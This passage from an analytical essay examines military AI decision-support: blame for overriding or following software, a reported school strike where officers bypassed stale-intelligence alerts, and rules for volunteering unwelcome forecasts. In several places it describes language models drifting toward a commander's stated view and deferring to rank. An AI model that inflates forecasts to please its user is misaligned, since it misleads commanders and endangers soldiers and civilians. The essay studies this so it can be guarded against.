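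When participants in the brain-bleed case learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing a bleed the AI had caught fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share fell from a half to a third after participants learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. A commander who overrides unreliable software therefore has reason to want its error record in evidence, and a headquarters that has never measured its software's errors can't offer that defence.

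The experiment supports the claim that people punish overrides that go wrong. It tells us less about whether they excuse people who follow a machine into a mistake, because participants weren't asked to judge a radiologist who ordered needless treatment after a false alarm. Other evidence is mixed. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports an experiment with 2,000 American adults. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give non-standard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many think. But in Ozer and colleagues' experiment on judges and algorithms, people blamed a judge at least as much for agreeing with a mistaken algorithm as for overruling a correct one.

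Generals also seldom face a jury of ordinary citizens. The people who decide their careers are mostly other officers and politicians, who may know more than jurors about the pressures of command or may want someone to blame.

### Judging the process

The usual reply to the incentive problem is to judge commanders on how they decided, whatever happened afterwards. They would have to show that they read the warning, made the checks that time allowed and had a sensible reason for the decision. Commanders who did this would face no penalty if a strike went wrong, but those who approved a strike without looking could be penalised even if the building turned out to be empty. The Rendulic case points in this direction, because the tribunal judged the danger as it appeared in 1944 and disregarded what the Soviet army later did.

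A follow-up to the radiology experiment suggests that ordinary people can judge this way, at least partly. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, an AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. The share of mock jurors who found fault was 75% when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, and 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, although the patient was no better off. If this holds for commanders, a recorded second look would reduce but not remove the blame for an honest mistake.

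Investigators would also have to ignore what they know about the outcome, which is difficult. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated the same decision as worse when it turned out badly, even though they had all the information the decision-maker had. An army could reduce this bias by reviewing some decisions before the reviewers learn the outcomes.

A rule about process can also become a formality. The US Army officers whom Wong and Gerras interviewed certified training that had never taken place. Officers under similar pressure might paste "reviewed, military necessity" into every override. That would satisfy a careless auditor but wouldn't help anyone inside the building. Process review therefore removes part of the incentive to follow the machine only if someone checks whether the recorded reasons were true.

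### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of the same compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance for the school.

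In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed alerts about old intelligence on possible targets in Iran. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. The officers received messages that the targets "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams. Two of the sources said the officers had ignored the alerts for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists.

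The reported alerts concerned the age of the data, and none of the accounts mentions an alert that this particular building was a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. The commanders therefore had a general warning but not the specific one that could have saved the school.

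Some staff seem to have been reassured when they received no specific warning. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir built tools to look for such problems.

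Bloomberg's sources also said that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high through every review, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, unless officers saw so many alerts about old data that they stopped treating the alerts as a reason for doubt. All of these details come from unnamed officials. By mid-October the Pentagon had not published its report, which officials said had been nearly complete for months, so no published American finding establishes who saw which alert.

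If CNN's account is right, a defence based on false alarms would be weak. The intelligence was years old, and an alert about its age does not depend on a forecast that may turn out wrong. Commanders could argue that they had only days to approve more than 1,000 targets, but the United States chose when to begin the attack, and the school was not firing at anyone. Removing one unverified building from the list would have been much easier than holding fire on an enemy gun during a battle.

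Criminal liability is less certain. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. According to the analysis that Lawyers, Guns & Money quotes, the strike was far worse than an ordinary mistake but not necessarily wilful enough to be a war crime under the Rome Statute, and Article 92 of the US military code is a more realistic basis for prosecution. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so American investigators and military courts will probably decide whether anyone is held responsible for the strike.

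Events after the strike give some support to the worry that leaders prefer not to ask. The Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews notable strikes in detail, and its findings could have served as evidence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered a review by early July. One source said that senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of the Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump. A US official said instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for reviewing the target afterwards.

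A dispute about an attack in Kuwait the next day shows that it can be just as hard to hold commanders accountable when the warnings come from people. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port that had no dedicated protection against drones, according to a survivor's complaint. International Business Times UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports that the complaint alleges people had raised the threat with a commanding general at least three times. The Army's report concluded that commanders had made every effort to prevent deaths, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The inquiry recommended no discipline, but the Army had set it up to establish the facts of the attack, not to look for misconduct. A complete log of the warnings would have helped establish what the general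 had heard, but holding anyone responsible would still have required a different inquiry.

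## Should the system volunteer bad news, and under what rules?

Suppose the general never asks the software about the attack on the town. The software could still work out the 45% figure, because it already has the supply reports, the terrain data and the enemy's last known positions. The headquarters has to decide in advance whether the software should show the general that figure without being asked, and whether anyone may switch this feature off.

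### A sceptic, a generator of options or an aid to intuition

Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, two retired officers at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, want software that volunteers a great deal of criticism. Their article *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) proposes a "Chief Skeptic", an AI whose main function is to maintain doubt. It would make planners list several rival explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them, a method developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. It would also reject phrases such as "we feel strongly" and require a probability instead. Their best argument is that leaders suppress criticism even though they know they need it, so it shouldn't depend on their asking for it.

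Woolley and McConnell argue from famous failures and did not test such a system. They think launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 would have been nearly indefensible if someone had calculated the probability of disaster. But NASA did have estimates. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. A sceptic that asked the managers for an estimate would have been told the risk was very low.

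A machine that disputes every plan has the same problem as a devil's advocate, because its objections carry little information. Woolley and McConnell seem aware of this, since they want a model that can determine "how, when, and why to disagree", but they don't explain how it would determine when.

French and Lindsay (Lisa Lindsay, not the Lindsay who wrote about prediction and judgement) worry more about officers who trust the machine too much in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (2022). They would limit AI to generating several courses of action and listing the advantages and drawbacks of each. It would never offer only one, because a single option turns into a "voice of authority". They don't explicitly forbid ranking the options, but a list with a clear winner would come close to offering only one.

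French and Lindsay cite a flight-simulator study by Linda Skitka and colleagues. Participants with an automated aid that was not fully reliable noticed 59% of the problems it failed to announce, while those without the aid noticed 97% of the same problems. This is a serious argument against unrequested warnings, because a staff used to receiving them may stop looking for trouble. French and Lindsay would still allow some, and suggest a calm reminder that civilians are probably present and that the rules forbid firing first. They compare this to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people found it easier to defy an authority once someone else had questioned it.

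A list of advantages and drawbacks can hide the most important fact. "Possible fuel shortage" would be one drawback among six whether its probability was 5% or 50%. The general needs that probability to choose between the options, and a system that gives it will often deliver bad news.

A gentler approach would use software to strengthen the commander's own intuition. Søren Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers for a 2022 study and found that they made key planning decisions by professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Software could help by narrowing the options when time is short, drawing diagrams of how a battle might develop, or warning commanders when they have not slept. The case for this is that commanders under pressure will rely on intuition whatever the software does, so it makes sense to improve that intuition.

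But the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that intuition becomes reliable only where events follow regular patterns and people get good feedback on their judgements. Large attacks offer little of either, so intuition is least trustworthy for the decisions where the 45% matters most. Software that narrows the options to those the general finds natural could also amount to flattery. Still, an aid to intuition can be uncomfortable, since a general may resent a message about being too tired to think clearly more than a low forecast.

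### Obeying the machine, or keeping it out

All these proposals leave the commander free to ignore the software. But Simpson argues in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that commanders have a duty to follow a system's recommendations if the army knows that these achieve its objectives better and at less risk to its people.

Simpson reaches this view by comparing soldiers with patients. Patients bear the risk of their own treatment, so they may reject an AI's plan because nobody can explain it. But soldiers have to follow orders, so a general who rejects a better plan for the same reason risks other people's lives. Simpson accepts that commanders would then deserve neither blame nor praise for following the system. Responsibility would move to the institutions that approved it.

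The argument depends on the army knowing that the system is better. The army might know this about convoy routes, where it can compare thousands of journeys, but to know it about attacks on defended towns it would need a long record of comparable attacks. Simpson points out that training can't fully replace such a record because a real enemy adapts. The army would also have to agree on the objective, but the division and the corps can reasonably value the same attack differently.

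At the other extreme, a government could keep decision-support systems out of any discussion of whether to go to war. No system has a convincing record on such decisions, and no country has authorised software to judge whether a war is worth fighting. The people who make these decisions are also few, and often tired and frightened, so one authoritative figure from a system could sway them all.

But exclusion would also keep out unwelcome forecasts. The United States may have come close to following this rule before the Iran war, since nobody has shown that an AI forecast influenced the decision, and it still ended up in a long war. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because an adviser could ask a chatbot and present its answer as a personal opinion. A narrower rule seems more practical. It would let software forecast specific consequences, such as how many weeks the supply of interceptor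 missiles would last, but bar it from recommending for or against war.

### Objections to volunteering by default

The most practical objection to volunteering bad news is alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones. The problem is well known in hospitals. Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk reported in 2013 that research had found between 72% and 99% of clinical alarms to be false. A military example may be the Minab strike, before which officers reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence.

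A headquarters can reduce the number of alarms by interrupting the general only when a problem would change the decision. Suppose the software checks 200 items a day and wrongly flags 2% of them, or four a day. If a serious problem occurs once in ten days, the general sees 40 false alarms for each real one. If the software interrupts only when a problem would lower the attack's chance of success below the 60% the general requires, there might be five false alarms for each real one. The software would have to add problems together, though, because three problems that each cut the chance of success by four points would individually leave a 70% plan above the threshold but together lower it to 58%.

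Another objection is that warnings cause delay, which can be as dangerous as a bad plan. The acceptable delay depends on what a check could reveal. Suppose the general thinks the true chance of success is equally likely to be 70% or 45%, and a day's reconnaissance would show which is right. Using the earlier values of 100 points for success, −150 for failure and zero for staying put, attacking now is worth −6.25 points on average, so the general would stay put. With reconnaissance, the general would attack only if the chance proved to be 70%, which makes the check worth 12.5 points. If waiting a day cut the chance of success by four percentage points, the check would still be worth 7.5 points. It becomes worthless only if waiting cuts the chance by ten percentage points or more. In a planning cycle of several days, most checks would easily be worth the delay, but a battery under missile attack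 has no time for one.

To avoid false precision, the software could replace a figure such as 45% with "30% to 60%, depending mainly on how fast enemy reinforcements arrive". This reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure and shows the intelligence officer what to find out.

Leaks are harder to deal with. An enemy who learned that the attackers gave themselves a 45% chance of success might decide to hold the town. Restricting who sees the figure reduces this risk, but also makes the figure easier to suppress.

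The last objection is that soldiers fight worse when they expect to lose, so publishing a 45% chance of success could reduce it to 35%. Commanders have long handled this by being candid with their planners while showing confidence to their troops. Before D-Day, Eisenhower told the invasion force that the Allies would accept "nothing less than full victory". He also drafted a short statement taking the blame if the landings failed, and kept it in his wallet. The objection is a good reason to withhold the forecast from the assault companies on the morning of the attack, but it doesn't justify hiding it from the general a week earlier.

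### How formal rules for human dissent have worked

Governments have written rules for passing unwelcome advice upwards. One is in section 151 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024). Congress passed the original version in 1986, in the same law that made the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, instead of the Chiefs as a group, the president's principal military adviser. If another member of the Joint Chiefs submits advice that disagrees with the Chairman's, the Chairman must present it at the same time as his own, without letting this unduly delay his own advice.

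In 2016 Congress repealed the Joint Chiefs' explicit duty to advise the president and certain other officials on request. It also allowed them to volunteer advice, including bad news, on their own judgement, after first informing the defence secretary and the Chairman.

Advice to the president is confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a chief has used these provisions. The rule stops a Chairman from filtering out other people's dissent but not from softening his own, as one of CNN's sources said General Caine did before the Iran war. It also covers only the members of the Joint Chiefs, so a machine's estimate would have to reach the president through a chief willing to adopt it.

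The State Department's Dissent Channel has a longer record. The department set it up in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could send policy disagreements directly to the secretary of state and other senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), the department's policy staff must acknowledge a message within two working days and give a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules forbid reprisals against the author.

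According to the same account, the channel has rarely changed policy. Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka and one of its first users, protested in 1971 against American inaction over mass killings in what is now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration kept its policy and pressed for his reassignment. Policy apparently did not change either after 51 diplomats sent a message on Syria in 2016, or after nearly 1,000 endorsed one on President Trump's travel ban in 2017. The main exception is a 1992 message on Bosnia, which some people credit with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement.

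The Foreign Service Journal (2023), the magazine of the diplomats' professional association, is more favourable. It reports that dissent messages have led officials to change policies and timelines, and that some influenced how leaders thought about a problem years later. This is plausible, but most of the files are classified, so outsiders can't check how often it happened.

The number of messages seems to depend heavily on who is in charge. By the magazine's count, the record was 33 messages in 1977, under President Carter. Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, written during the Reagan administration, gives 28 for that year but only five for the year before its publication, and reports that many officers were afraid to use the channel. The pattern may be repeating. State Department (2026) rules still refer to the channel, but AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity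 is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*, retelling a *New York Times* report, says training for new staff no longer mentions it. A written ban on reprisals evidently does not reassure people who think their leaders are hostile.

Leaks have damaged the channel too. Both the Syria message and the travel-ban message reached the press, and a document is hard to keep confidential while nearly 1,000 people are signing it. A former official quoted in Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023) said leaks had further soured relations between the first Trump administration and career staff.

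Britain tried to change habits instead of creating a channel for dissent. The Ministry of Defence's *The Good Operation* (2018) includes a one-page guide to "reasonable challenge", based on lessons from Sir John Chilcot's 2016 report on the Iraq War. Under the guide, people who are challenged should consider the challenge seriously, explain why if they reject it, and never sideline the challenger afterwards. They should not expect the challenger to have a solution ready. Challengers should raise the matter early, keep it short, bring evidence and consider a private conversation before a big meeting.

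Some of this advice comes close to the unspoken rules that keep subordinates quiet. An officer with a vague worry and no evidence could read the guide and decide to say nothing. The advice suits software better, because a machine can easily deliver bad news early, briefly and in private, and it can show its evidence without needing courage.

Little is known about whether the guidance has worked. The government's reply to a parliamentary committee, printed in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot inquiry* (2018), listed induction courses, a 24-hour case study for senior leaders and a "shadow board" of junior officials who discuss the same papers as their seniors. These activities don't show that ministers heard more disagreement. In March 2018 the government described its processes as "Chilcot compliant". Britain joined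 air strikes on Syria a few weeks later, after a chemical attack in Douma, and The Tablet's *Did the May administration follow its own prescriptions* questioned whether ministers had kept to their own rules.

None of these arrangements guarantees that a leader will change course. At best, they get the disagreement to the right person and oblige that person to respond, which is a reasonable aim for a machine's warning too.

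### When to ask, and what

A headquarters first has to choose whether the software gives its estimate before or after the general states a preference. Giving it before helps keep the estimate independent, because both language models and staff officers tend to drift towards a view they have heard. But the software's figure may then influence everyone else. A supply officer who would have said 70% might say 55% after seeing the software's 45%, and the general would lose an independent opinion.

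The general, the main staff officers and the software could avoid this by each recording an estimate before seeing anyone else's. This takes a few minutes, but it works less well late in planning, because by then the staff has built the plan around the general's guidance and everyone knows what the general wants. The general's estimate should probably stay private at first, since people find it harder to abandon a figure they have announced.

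The next choice is whether to fix the questions in advance. A headquarters could ask the software the same few questions about every plan, such as how likely the attack is to succeed, whether the fuel will last, how many soldiers and civilians may die, and what new information would change the answer most. Nobody then has to be brave enough to ask, and a low estimate doesn't look like an attack on the general, because the software answers the same questions about every plan. Eisenhower's regular weather forecasts had the same advantage.

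If the questions are fixed, planners will learn to write plans that do well on them, and the list will miss unusual dangers. Adding an open question about how the plan is most likely to fail would help with both problems. Fixed questions would also remove much of the need for interruptions. The software could answer them at set points in the planning and interrupt in between only if new information took the plan across the general's threshold. This seems a better default than constant argument or silence.

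### Who sees the answer

If only the general sees the 45%, a leak is less likely, but the general can ignore the figure without anyone knowing, and the people who could spot a mistake in it never see it. If the whole headquarters sees it, the supply officer may feel safer raising the fuel problem, but a leak is more likely. If each person who sees the figure has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five recipients and about 63% with 100. A sensible compromise is to show the estimate to the general, the chief of staff and the officers responsible for the information it depends on most.

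It is harder to decide whether the estimate should also go to the corps. A reckless general can hide every warning if it never does, but if it always does, the corps commander may start running the division's battles and the general may stop asking the software anything. The law on the Joint Chiefs suggests a middle course, which is to send the estimate up with the general's own view, without delaying the decision. The corps would then see the 45% beside the prisoner's report of an ammunition shortage. To protect the general's freedom, the headquarters could do this only when failure would endanger other divisions or the software warns of serious harm to civilians.

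The Dissent Channel also raises the question of whether anyone outside the chain of command should see a rejected warning. In July 2021 diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government's forces could soon collapse, and members of Congress later demanded the message. One ambassador, in an article listed on Just Security's *US Foreign Service* page, argued that releasing it with suitable redactions would support accountability. The Congressional Research Service raises the opposing concern that diplomats will write less, or less frankly, if they expect Congress to read their messages. The prospect of Congress reading a system's forecasts wouldn't affect the software in this way, but it might make the officers who choose its questions more timid.

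### Settings, reasons and scores

The headquarters must also decide who may change the settings, since a new warning threshold or definition of success can hide bad news. The safest arrangement is to have someone outside the general's chain of command control the thresholds, the definitions and the standing instructions to the language model. But an outsider may be slow to respond when conditions change, and may not understand why a threshold that worked in the desert is useless in a city. A headquarters could therefore let the general change a setting as long as the screen shows the change, and who made it, beside every later estimate. Showing this notice takes very little work, but it helps only if someone reads it.

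A written reason for each override would make the general think again and would help later investigators. After the Iraq Inquiry, the British government rejected a similar idea from the Better Government Initiative, a group of former senior officials. The group had proposed that ministers give a formal written direction when they go ahead with a policy against officials' advice. The government told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that this risked "unnecessary antagonism" between officials and the prime minister, and that National Security Council minutes already recorded different views. The committee said it was disappointed with the government's response as a whole.

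In Britain, if a minister wants to spend public money in a way that a department's top official considers improper or poor value, the official can object in writing. The minister can still go ahead, but has to issue a written direction, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee can then see that the official was not responsible. The government argued that this procedure exists because the official answers personally for the money, whereas ministers alone answer for policy. By that reasoning, a general, who answers for the attack, need not explain in writing why he or she overruled the software.

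The better argument for requiring a written reason is that others can learn from it. One sentence would often be enough, such as "Prisoner reports ammunition shortage; software does not have this". Requiring reasons only for overrides would make it easier to follow the machine than to overrule it, and would add to the fear of blame that logs already create. The general should therefore also have to write a one-sentence reason when following the software against the staff's advice. In a fast battle the general could record the reason the next day, though by then knowing the outcome may have distorted the general's memory of it.

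Finally, the headquarters has to decide whether to score the forecasts afterwards. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, recommends reports after each action on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Boards that look only at failures would miss times when the software was right and the general ignored it, so the regular reports matter more.

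Scoring takes staff time, and people will try to make their scores look good. An officer who knows that forecasts affect promotion may make only easy predictions. A commander may also claim afterwards that the aim was only to reach the edge of the town. *The Good Operation*, a Ministry of Defence guide, addresses this second problem by telling officials to measure progress against the original goal unless the government has formally changed it. A headquarters could apply the same rule by recording, before the attack, what counts as success. It could also keep the scores out of personnel files so that officers have less reason to avoid difficult predictions.

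### What the Pentagon asks of its models

Current American policy calls for military AI to be truthful, in a limited sense. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with their ability to give "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". It orders the department's AI office to set benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days and to make them a primary criterion for buying models. It also requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of the models.

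The passage is about political bias and opens with the statement that diversity programmes and "social ideology" have no place in the department. A model could pass a test of political neutrality and still raise its forecast from 45% to 60% after reading that the general is confident. The passage also covers only responses to prompts, and the memorandum has no rule on whether a system should volunteer a warning, who should receive it or who may suppress it. An armed force could have such a rule in internal or classified instructions that outsiders would not see.

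Other parts of the memorandum may work against candour. The department wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test whether they defer to rank. It also says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The memorandum's funding rule could matter more. Future funding is to depend mainly on measures of how much people use a system and how much it affects the mission. Usage is easy to count, but people tend to prefer and return to models that agree with them. If officers stop using a tool that keeps forecasting failure, the department could cut it even if its forecasts were accurate. The objectivity benchmarks could guard against this if they also tested whether a model's forecast changes when the model is told what the commander wants.
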